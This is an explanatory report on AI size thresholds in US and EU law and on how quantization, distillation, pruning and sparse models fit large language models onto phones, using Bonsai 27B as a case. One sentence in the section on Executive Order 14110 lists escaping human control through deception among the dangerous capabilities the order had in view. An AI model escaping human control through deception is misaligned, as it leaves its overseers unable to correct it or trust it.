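# Model-Size Thresholds in AI Regulation When Capable Models Run on Phones

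## Three measures of a model's size: parameters, training compute and memory

Several jurisdictions regulate artificial intelligence partly by model size. Their rules place extra duties, such as safety testing and notifying the authorities, on developers of the largest models, because larger models have tended to be more capable and so more dangerous in the wrong hands. Legislators have measured size by a model's parameters, which are the learned numbers that make it up, and by the amount of computation used to train it. A legal cutoff in either unit is a size threshold. A third measure, the memory a model takes up, determines which machines can run it.

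Two versions of a model can have the same number of parameters and nearly the same training compute but need very different amounts of memory. In July 2026 the Californian start-up PrismML released Bonsai 27B, a compressed version of Qwen3.6 27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B*, the original occupies roughly 54 GB with each parameter stored in 16 bits, far too much for any phone. The smallest Bonsai version occupies 3.9 GB, about a fourteenth as much, and runs on an iPhone 17 Pro. PrismML kept all 27 billion parameters but stored each in about one bit, so a rule that counts parameters would treat the two versions alike. Their training compute is also nearly the same, since the phone version's total is the original's plus whatever the conversion added.

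### Models, weights and where they run

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe a model as many numerical values, called parameters, arranged in a certain way, called the architecture. To train a language model, developers split text into tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of an English word), have the model predict each next token, and adjust the parameters to make the right answer slightly more likely. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, usually takes two to four months on thousands of processors, according to Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service.

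Once training ends, the parameters stop changing. Running the finished model means using those fixed numbers to compute one new token after another. Anyone can do this with the file or files that hold the parameters, called the weights, and a machine with enough memory. They don't need the training data or a cluster of processors.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. On-device deployment means running a model on the user's own hardware, without a server. Bonsai is an open-weight model that can run on-device, but a model can be one without the other. Many companies rent out open-weight models from data centres, and a phone maker can build a model into its operating system without publishing the weights.

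### Memory

The size of the weights follows from one multiplication:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

At 16 bits each, 27 billion parameters take up 54 GB. At 1.125 bits each, they take up 3.8 GB. The fraction arises because each group of parameters shares a scaling factor, which must also be stored. The advertised size is 3.9 GB because the model has slightly more than 27 billion parameters. A popular "4-bit" version of the same Qwen model averages 5.2 bits per parameter, so it takes up 17.6 GB rather than the 13.5 GB its label suggests.

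A running model needs working memory beyond its weights, and the amount grows with the length of the text it is handling. PrismML's *Ternary-Bonsai-27B-gguf*, the model card for a larger version meant for laptops, lists 7.15 GB of weights, with memory use rising from 8.4 GB for a text of 4,000 tokens to 14.7 GB for one of 100,000.

A phone also doesn't give all its memory to one app. On a 12 GB iPhone, a model gets about 6 GB, according to PrismML. In Separate Concerns' *Mobile AI is different* (2026), an engineer who builds models for phones says an app on an 8 GB handset can't reliably use more than about 2 GB before the system shuts it down. Two gigabytes hold 4 billion parameters at 4 bits each, leaving none for working memory. Some new phones also have less memory than their predecessors because memory has become so expensive. A "phone-sized" model can therefore have anywhere from a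 few billion parameters on an ordinary handset to Bonsai's 27 billion on an expensive one.

### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single addition or multiplication of the kind of number computers use for decimals. It is a total, like the distance on a car's odometer, and has nothing to do with how fast the chips ran. For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

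training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

The 6 in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more. The formula leaves out some work that grows with the length of the training texts, but Erben and colleagues found that this matters little in practice. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, while their detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 7% more.

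A developer can also calculate the total from the hardware used, by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, a thousand A100s would take about a year to perform 10^25 operations, though real training runs reach only 20% to 60% of peak speed.

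Sparse models use only some of their parameters for each token, and their training compute depends on that number rather than the total. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has about 670 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. Qwen2.5-32B uses all of its 33 billion parameters for every token. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of models, puts the training compute at 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 and 3.5 × 10^24 for Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek-V3 therefore has about twenty times as many parameters but took almost the same compute to train. Memory depends on the total number of parameters, because any of them may be needed for the next token.

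A model's training compute doesn't depend on how many bits each parameter takes up. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. Shrinking the model's file after training doesn't lower the total.

### Converting compute into parameters

Turning a compute threshold into a parameter count requires an assumption about how much text the developer used. The classic assumption, about 20 tokens per parameter, comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models to find the best use of a fixed compute budget, and concluded that parameters and training data should grow in proportion. To test this, they built Chinchilla with the same compute budget as the earlier Gopher. Chinchilla had 70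 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion and was trained on four times as much data. It did better across a wide range of tasks, so even in 2022 the parameter count alone was a poor guide to which model was stronger.

For a model with N parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the formula gives 6 × N × 20N, or 120N². This reaches 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, at about 290 billion parameters. It reaches 10^26 FLOP, the threshold that American rules have mostly used, at about 910 billion.

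Developers have since moved well away from 20. Hoffmann's ratio makes the best use of a training budget, but a company that expects heavy use also cares what the model costs to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes how developers deliberately train small models far past the ratio because the result is cheap to run. By August 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, recent open-weight models had about 20 times as much data per parameter as the Chinchilla rule suggests. That is some 400 tokens per parameter, and it moves the conversion a long way:

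| Training tokens per parameter | Parameters at 10^23 FLOP | Parameters at 10^25 FLOP | Parameters at 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 29 billion | 290 billion | 910 billion |
| 400 | 6.5 billion | 65 billion | 200 billion |

A model with 4 billion parameters would need about 417 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The largest training set among the small models that the European Commission examined had 36 trillion tokens. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on that many tokens would take less than a tenth of the threshold compute.

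Larger phone models come closer to the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. A model with 27 billion parameters would reach it if trained on 62 trillion tokens, and would get more than halfway there with 36 trillion. Qwen2.5-32B, which is slightly bigger and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, used about a third of the threshold amount. A phone-sized model that its developer trained directly therefore stays below the threshold, by a huge margin at 4 billion parameters and by a factor of perhaps two or three at 27 billion.

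These sums cover only pre-training, the long first phase on general text, so the operations used in later phases must be added. Pre-training made up 90% to 99% of all training compute when the EU drafted its act, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, but developers now rely more on later phases, for instance to improve a model's reasoning.

The EU also has a much lower threshold, which some phone-sized models cross. The European Commission treats 10^23 FLOP of training compute as a sign that a language model is "general-purpose", a category with lighter duties. One of its examples has only 600 million parameters but reaches 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Not all frontier models exceed 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan (2026) reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models his company,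 Anthropic, released in 2026 used less than that.

### Why regulators want a number at all

These figures are appealing for practical reasons, but none of them measures danger. Compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, warns that definitions built on one proxy after another are prone to drift from their original purpose.

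The first advantage of training compute is that developers can estimate it before training starts. On Erben and colleagues' timeline, a developer has an architecture, a rough parameter count and a planned amount of data one to three months beforehand, which is all the formula needs. In the last two weeks before training, the configuration is final and the company has committed the money. Erben and colleagues would have developers notify the authorities then. Nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists or count its users before its release.

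Training compute is also easy to calculate and check. Developers already track their computing costs closely, and a cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm roughly how much work they did without learning anything about the model's design. For open-weight models, the parameter count is even easier to check, because anyone with the file can read it. Training compute can't be read from the weights in the same way, so an outsider who has only the file must rely on what the developer discloses.

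A numerical threshold also leaves less room for dispute than the phrase "high-impact capabilities" in the EU's act, which lawyers could argue over for years. The European Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error. Erben and colleagues report that the parameter method and the hardware method typically agree, and differ by at most a factor of two even when some inputs are guesses. An error of that size can change which side of the threshold a model falls on if it is close, but training compute varies so much between models that most are far from the threshold.

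Heim and Koessler add that training compute is hard to game, since a developer who uses less of it to stay under the threshold will generally get a weaker model. But they don't want regulators to rely heavily on it alone. In their scheme, a compute threshold is a first filter that determines who must report and run tests, and the test results then help determine which safeguards the model needs.

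### What a developer loses when a model runs offline

A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers handles every exchange. It can screen requests, suspend an account used to write malware, fix a fault for all users overnight, or shut the model down. These powers come from running the server, so a person who downloads the weights doesn't get them.

When a model runs on a phone, its developer loses sight of users' queries. PrismML's model card advertises that prompts and data stay on the device and that the model works without a connection. This benefits people with confidential files, but it also leaves the developer with no record of what people ask, so it can't notice a pattern of misuse or a failure that its own tests missed. An app can be built to report back, but anyone with open weights can run them in software that doesn't.

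Without a server, the developer also has no account to suspend. A downloaded model works for anyone who has the file, and the developer may not know who that is.

Whether a developer can withdraw a model depends on how it was released. A company that ships a closed model inside an app or operating system can replace it with an update, at least on phones that come back online. Open weights are harder to withdraw. PrismML released Bonsai under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the files, and which the company can't later revoke for people who keep to its terms. Others soon began sharing copies. LM Studio Community's *Bonsai-27B-GGUF*, a repackaged copy of the one-bit model on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, shows 490,222 downloads in a single month, though one person or automated script can download a file many times. Another user, squ0sh, has re-uploaded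 the iPhone version as *Bonsai-27B-mlx-1bit*. If PrismML took down its own pages, these copies would stay up, and if Hugging Face then removed them too, the files already on phones and laptops would still work. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in open weights can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install it.

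## Which laws count parameters and which count training compute

In the United States and the European Union, almost every size threshold that imposes duties is based on training compute. Parameter counts appear in a revoked American executive order and in the preamble and annexes of the EU's AI Act, but none of these texts has ever imposed a duty on developers based on parameter count alone. How the law treats a 27-billion-parameter model on a phone therefore depends mostly on how much compute was used to train it.

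### An American order with two definitions

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, created a category called the "dual-use foundation model". *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* quotes the definition in full. The model had to be trained on broad data, generally with self-supervision (learning by predicting parts of the data itself), be useful in a wide range of contexts, and contain "at least tens of billions of parameters". It also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would. The order's three examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception.

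The order didn't define "tens of billions". Read literally, the phrase starts at 20 billion, because a single ten isn't "tens". A looser reading would start at 10 billion. A 27B model meets the threshold under either reading, whether or not it is compressed. A developer could have argued that "tens" implies a larger number, but nothing in the text supports a particular one.

Size was only one condition, though, and a model had to meet them all. The definition therefore excluded both a 27B model without dangerous abilities and a 4B model with them. A model that met every condition was covered even if its developer shipped it with safeguards meant to stop people from using its dangerous abilities.

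The duty to report to the government depended on a different test. The order told the Department of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting. Until it did, companies had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences, such as DNA. The number of parameters didn't matter. Both limits counted "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer couldn't avoid them by training in integer arithmetic.

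Few phone-sized models could have met both tests. A language model with 27 billion parameters would need more than 600 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, about 17 times the largest training set among the European Commission's small-model examples. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, so a model small enough for a phone could have crossed it.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and neither definition has applied since.

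### From a billion parameters to 10^23 operations in the EU

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a parameter threshold in recital 98. A recital is a paragraph in a law's preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but creates no duties. Under recital 98, models with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, should count as general enough to do a wide range of tasks competently. This matters because the act places duties on providers of "general-purpose" models. A provider is a company or person that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name.

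In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission replaced the one-billion-parameter threshold with a training compute threshold. It reasoned that training compute combines the number of parameters and the amount of training data into one number that providers can estimate fairly easily. It chose 10^23 FLOP as the compute typically used to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. To count as general-purpose, a model should exceed that figure and be able to generate language, or images or video from text.

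The recital and the guidelines don't cover the same models. By the usual formula, a model with a billion parameters needs about 17 trillion training tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP. Trained on 2 trillion, it would meet the recital's parameter count but use only 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, well short of the Commission's figure. A 4B model reaches 10^23 FLOP at about 4 trillion tokens and a 27B model at about 620 billion, which is very little by current standards. Large phone models are therefore almost certain to count as general-purpose, while the status of the smallest ones depends on how many tokens they were trained on.

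The Commission had proposed a lower figure in its public consultation. It raised it after deciding that the example models below 10^23 were academic and non-profit research projects, and so not typical of what the act should cover.

The 10^23 FLOP figure is only an indicator. Under the guidelines, a model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, and a broadly competent model is general-purpose even if it was trained with less than 10^23. The guidelines don't bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, but they set out how the Commission will enforce it.

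The duties above this lower threshold are mostly paperwork. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

Providers of open-weight models can be exempt from some of these obligations. If the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model for free, and the provider publishes the weights along with information about the architecture and use, only the copyright policy and the training summary are still required. Bonsai's Apache 2.0 licence meets the licence condition. PrismML probably has no provider obligations anyway, since the Commission's indicator for when modifying another company's model makes someone a provider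 is a third of the original training compute.

These duties apply even if a model runs offline. Under the guidelines, a model is placed on the market when someone first offers it there for download from a public repository, inside a mobile app or as a physical copy. A developer may still have to document how it made a model even when it can no longer see how people use it.

### The EU's 10^25 presumption

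The EU AI Act places heavier duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk" than on other general-purpose models. Under Article 51, a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Since this is hard to establish in advance, the act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

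A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will, which can happen before training starts. The notification gives the estimated compute to two significant figures and explains how the provider arrived at it. A provider that expects to stay below the threshold must keep tracking the model's total compute throughout its life, in case later training pushes it over.

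The provider of a systemic-risk model has four further duties:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the EU
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse

An open licence no longer exempts the provider from anything.

A provider can rebut the presumption by arguing in its notification that the model, despite its training compute, doesn't match the most advanced ones, and can support this with actual or forecast benchmark results. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. Promising safeguards won't rebut the presumption, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties lapse, but the provider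 must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

A developer that trained a 27B phone model on 65 trillion tokens, just enough to cross 10^25 FLOP, would have to notify the Commission. But it would have a decent case that a model of that size doesn't match the most capable models. The Commission also doesn't treat "high-impact" as a fixed level of ability, so a model that would have led the field in 2024 may not qualify in 2026.

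A company that compresses its own large model has a weaker case for calling the result a new model. The guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. If the original took more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train, storing its parameters in fewer bits doesn't create a new model that falls below the threshold.

### Designation below the threshold

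The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It may do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the act's scientific panel. The provider's extra duties start when the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

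Prighter's *Annex XIII*, a compliance firm's copy of the annex, lists the criteria for designation. The number of parameters comes first, followed by the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output the model handles, benchmark results, and the model's reach. The annex sets no minimum number of parameters, so a small model isn't excluded. The European Commission adds, in answers to questions about AI agents, that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

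The Commission would find it hard to justify designating a phone-sized model that trails the frontier on the basis of capabilities, because the standard is equivalence with the most advanced models. It could instead base the designation on impact. The annex presumes a high impact on the EU market once a model has been made available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission must also consider the number of registered end-users, but the annex sets no figure for this.

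An open-weight model running offline may have no registered users. For example, nobody needs an account with PrismML to run a copy of Bonsai. Downloads of the repackaged copies may not add to either count, since a download isn't a registration.

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, tried to make reach measurable and ran into the same difficulty. It defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. It proposes that the companies offering access report monthly figures, such as how many registered users sent more than a set number of requests. For services without registration, it proposes counting IP addresses instead. Both methods require someone to run a server that receives the requests.

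Röttger and colleagues exclude people who run a model for their own use from the user count. They don't expect such use to add much to a count that would probably have to reach millions, and they think it impractical to make individuals report it. They also reject Hugging Face download figures, which don't measure how many people use a model in a given month or how many of them live in the EU.

Leaving out private use was reasonable when it meant hobbyists with powerful computers, but it is harder to defend if millions of people run models on their phones. The researchers were also concerned with a particular harm, that a biased model could gradually shift what a whole society believes. They doubt that a model's reach alone could cause a catastrophe. So even an accurate count of offline users would be little help in determining whether one of them was using a model to write malware.

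The users of a closed model built into a phone's operating system might be easier to count, because they often have an account with the phone maker and the annex doesn't specify who must hold the register. But the phone maker could argue that its customers registered for a phone, not a model, and the annex's wording doesn't settle whether that registration counts.

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models (European Commission, *Article 52*). The Commission's general FAQ explains the power to designate models below the threshold but doesn't name any designated models.

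### Revising the EU figure

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure without new legislation. Article 51(3), as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires it to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does this by delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers granted in the original law. The article gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change, but it sets no deadline and doesn't specify whether the number should rise or fall.

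As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same ability, so a regulator that wants to keep catching models of a given ability would have to lower its compute threshold. But the compute used for the largest models has grown quickly, so a regulator that can examine only a few models would have to raise it. In 2025, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 because, in their view, 10^25 catches too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They argued that a compute threshold works best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also suggested reviewing the threshold twice a year or tying it to the frontier, for instance by setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run.

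Raising the compute threshold would leave phone-sized models further below it. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, training a 27B model on 36 trillion tokens would use only about 6% of that amount. Designation would then be the only realistic way to bring such a model into the systemic-risk class in its own right.

LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises a news report on an internal Commission note from February 2026. The note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and moved work on the systemic-risk criteria down the list. If those are the criteria in Annex XIII, the Commission planned to review the threshold before addressing the rules for models below it.

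By April there was still no commitment to a new figure. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months. In July the EU amended the AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus. The summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) mentions later deadlines for high-risk systems, a ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images, and simpler paperwork for smaller companies, but doesn't mention the compute threshold.

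Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission still depends heavily on what providers tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a November open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complained that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations, including those about compute, which can't be determined from a model's weights.

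### American states and Congress

American legislators kept the 10^26 figure from Biden's order and dropped its parameter count. California tried first, with the bill SB 1047. The version the state senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered models trained with enough compute that people could reasonably expect them to perform as well as a 10^26 model from 2024. As training methods improved, that second test could have covered models trained with well under 10^26 operations, perhaps eventually some that fit on a phone.

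After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced the second test with a cost test, so that a model had to exceed 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million to train. The final text also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model, but only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Making a phone version of an existing model takes far less computing and money. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

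Three states have since passed laws on frontier models. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Maldonado) compares their definitions. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and applies its strictest rules only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. New York's RAISE Act originally had a similar compute threshold, a $100 million cost test and a clause on distilled models, which are small models trained on the output of larger ones. Amendments in March 2026 removed the cost test and the distillation clause and adopted California's wording. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition.

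These laws address catastrophes, meaning mass casualties or billions of dollars in damage. Maldonado describes the burden on developers as risk frameworks, audits and reporting duties. Congress has not passed an equivalent law, but a bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act, would write the same 10^26 definition into federal law.

Nobody had trained a model with 10^26 operations when Biden's order introduced that threshold. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025. SB 53 requires an annual reassessment of the definition, while the European Commission can change the EU threshold itself whenever it judges that necessary.

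Phone-sized models are much further from the thresholds in the state laws than from the EU's. A 27B model released in California would fall far short of the definition of a frontier model. In the EU, its developer would need at least a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Less than twice the training data of the longest-trained small models would be enough to trigger the presumption of systemic risk.

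| Rule | Measure and number | What crossing it brings | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, definition | At least tens of billions of parameters, plus dangerous capabilities | No duty from size alone | Revoked January 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110, interim test | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Reports to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047, final version | 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million | Nothing, as it never became law | Vetoed September 2024 |
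| EU AI Act, recital 98 | 1 billion parameters, plus a large amount of training data | Suggests a model is general-purpose | In force, creates no duty itself |
| EU guidelines | 10^23 FLOP, plus output of language, images or video | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary | Guidelines not binding; duties enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 FLOP | Notification, evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Enforceable since August 2026 |
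| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | Parameters (no minimum), compute, reach and other criteria | Systemic-risk duties, if the Commission designates the model | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Frontier safety rules, strictest above $500 million in revenue | Enacted |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Frontier safety rules | Enacted, amended March 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | Frontier safety rules | Enacted |
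| Great American AI Act | 10^26 operations | Would create a federal definition | House draft |

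## How compression fits a large model on a phone

Engineers have four main ways to fit a language model on a phone. They can store each parameter in fewer bits (quantization), train a small model on the output of a larger one (distillation), remove parameters (pruning), or build a model that uses few of its parameters at a time and leave the rest in the phone's storage. Many language models made for phones combine several of these methods. The methods change different measures of size, so two models that need the same memory can have very different parameter counts and training compute.

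Phones still rarely run large models. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that flagship phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola could by this year run models of up to roughly 4 billion parameters at 4 bits per parameter. It attributes the spread of language models on phones more to small models becoming good enough than to better chips.

### Quantization

Quantization rounds each parameter to one of a short list of values. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values, four bits can distinguish 16, and one bit only two. If those two values were always −1 and +1, the model would lose all information about how large its parameters were. Engineers therefore divide the parameters into groups and store one ordinary number, a scaling factor, for each group. When the model runs, the software multiplies each rounded value by its group's factor.

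A group of four weights might be 0.31, −0.12, 0.05 and −0.28. A simple one-bit scheme keeps only the signs and uses the average magnitude, 0.19, as the scaling factor, so the weights become 0.19, −0.19, 0.19 and −0.19. A ternary scheme also allows zero, so it can round the two small weights to zero and represent the large ones more accurately, as 0.295, 0, 0 and −0.295.

PrismML groups weights in sets of 128 that share a 16-bit scaling factor. In one-bit Bonsai 27B, each weight therefore takes up one bit for its sign plus 16/128 of a bit for its share of the factor, or 1.125 bits. In the ternary version, each weight has one of three values, which carries about 1.585 bits of information, or 1.71 bits with its share of the scaling factor. The ternary model would then be 5.9 GB, but PrismML's current software stores each value in two bits, which raises the size to about 7.2 GB. That exceeds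 the roughly 6 GB available on a 12 GB iPhone, so PrismML recommends the one-bit version for phones.

Rounding the weights introduces errors, and a few unusually large weights make them worse. One large weight in a group widens the range that the rounded values must cover, so the small weights around it round to zero or to values that are far too big. SpinQuant, a method Meta used for the phone versions of its Llama 3.2 models, works on a finished model and mathematically rotates the weights so that the largest ones stand out less. The alternative is quantization-aware training, in which the developer trains the model further while it runs with rounded weights, so that the weights adjust to the rounding. Google published versions of its Gemma 4 models made this way in June 2026 (Lacombe and Sanseviero, 2026, *Gemma 4 QAT models*).

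PrismML reports that one-bit Bonsai keeps about 90% of the original's average benchmark score. Measurements on an independent developer's model page, *Bonsai-27B for hipfire (.hfq)*, suggest that this is unusually good for the size. The page compares how far the next-token predictions of several compressed versions of the Qwen model stray from those of a 4-bit version. Bonsai's 3.80 GB file strayed about as little as the developer's own 8.58 GB 2-bit version.

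Quantization doesn't change the parameter count and usually adds little to the training compute. PrismML's model card doesn't include the compute used for Bonsai's conversion, but its likely scale can be estimated. If the original model was trained on 36 trillion tokens, it took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Training it on another 100 billion tokens to repair rounding errors would add 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.3%.

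Only the memory changes, and even that depends on how someone saves the file. PrismML also publishes an unpacked version of the one-bit model for software that can't read one-bit weights. According to PrismML's *1-bit Bonsai 27B*, this version takes up about 54 GB, as much as the uncompressed original, because it stores every rounded weight in 16 bits. Under a rule based on file size, it would count as fourteen times larger than the one-bit file, even though both hold the same model.

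### Distillation

Distillation trains a new, smaller model, the student, to reproduce the output of a large model, the teacher. The developer runs the teacher on a great deal of text and records either the text it writes or the probability it gives to every possible next token. The probabilities are more informative because they include the alternatives to the right answer. If the teacher gives "sofa" 60% and "couch" 35%, the student learns from a single example that the words are nearly interchangeable.

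Apple has used distillation to make models for its phones. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* quotes Apple's vice president of AI, Amar Subramanya, calling the company's 2026 models "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini". That suggests Google's Gemini models were the teachers. Apple's smallest 2026 model has 3 billion parameters.

Google also trained its earlier Gemma 3 models by distillation. It released their successor, Gemma 4, on 2 April 2026, according to *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (2026), which summarises the official model card. The smallest version, E2B, is an open-weight model small enough for a phone, with 2.3 billion "effective" parameters, and can handle texts of up to 128,000 tokens. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page, it can run completely offline. Bonggolto (2026) reported in *Google's latest Pixel AI push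 keeps your data on your phone* that Google added a version in July built for the chip in its own Pixel phones.

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists 5 billion total parameters for E2B, compared with 2.3 billion "effective" ones. Most of the difference lies in lookup tables that hold a set of numbers for each token in the model's vocabulary. The model reads only the rows for the tokens it is processing and never multiplies by the whole table, so the phone can keep the tables outside its working memory. The Decoder reports that quantized E2B takes up about 1.3 GB on a device. At 4 bits, 2.3 billion parameters need 1.15 GB and 5 billion need 2.5 GB, so the reported figure appears to leave out the tables.

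A distilled model's parameter count is simply the student's. Its training compute is harder to pin down, because the teacher's work can count in full, in part or not at all. The published sizes don't show which teacher Google used for E2B, if any, but suppose it was the 31-billion-parameter model in the same family and that both models trained on 10 trillion tokens:

- Training the student takes 6 operations per parameter per token, or 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP.
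- Running the teacher over the same text takes about 2 operations per parameter per token. This adds 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than four times the student's own training.
- Training the teacher took 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting that as well brings the total to 2.6 × 10^24.

The highest total is about nineteen times the lowest, for the same 2.3 billion effective parameters. An outsider can't tell from the student's size which teacher it had or how much computing went into that teacher.

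Distillation also takes far more work than quantization, because the developer has to train a model from scratch or nearly so. Google used 4,096 of its own AI chips to pre-train E2B.

### Pruning

Pruning removes the parts of a trained model that contribute least to its output. To find them, the developer runs sample text through the model and estimates how much the output would change without each weight or group of weights. Some further training usually restores the lost performance, though one-shot methods such as SparseGPT skip this step.

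Removing whole layers or rows of weights produces an ordinary smaller model. For example, cutting 8 of a model's 32 equal-sized layers removes a quarter of the layers' parameters and the memory they took up.

Developers can also set individual weights to zero, which does less damage because they can choose the least useful weights anywhere in the model. But the zeros still take up memory unless the software leaves them out and records where the other weights belong. A common pattern keeps two weights out of every four. At 4 bits each, the two remaining weights take up 8 bits and their positions another 4, so removing half the weights shrinks the group from 16 bits to 12, saving only a quarter of the memory. Phones and laptops also need special software to run faster with this pattern, such as the program for Apple's graphics chips in *metalSPARSE* (2026).

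Setting weights to zero makes a model's parameter count debatable. A 27B model with half its weights set to zero still has 27 billion positions but only 13.5 billion nonzero weights, and a parameter threshold would have to specify which number counts. The training compute is clearer, because the remaining weights came from the original training run. The total includes all of that run's compute, plus any used to repair the model.

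Pruning alone rarely gets a large model onto a phone. A 27B model at 4 bits is 13.5 GB, and a developer would have to remove about 70% of it to reach 4 GB. Engineers usually combine pruning with other methods. The engineer who writes at Separate Concerns describes pruning models, replacing individual layers with smaller ones trained to imitate them, and sometimes designing a new model for phones and distilling the whole original into it.

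### Sparse models and flash storage

Sparse models use only some of their parameters for each token, unlike dense models such as Qwen3.6 27B, which use all of them. Most of a sparse model's parameters are divided into blocks called experts, and a small component called the router selects a few experts for each token. The total parameter count includes every expert, while the active count includes only the parameters used for one token.

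Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has about 35 billion parameters in total and about 3 billion active for each token, as its name indicates. The model has 40 layers with 256 experts each, and the router selects eight per layer. Each token passes through 320 of the 10,240 experts, plus some parts that every token uses.

Normally all the experts have to be in the phone's working memory. Engineers avoid this by keeping the whole model in flash storage, which holds apps and photos and is many times larger than working memory. The software copies experts into memory when the router selects them.

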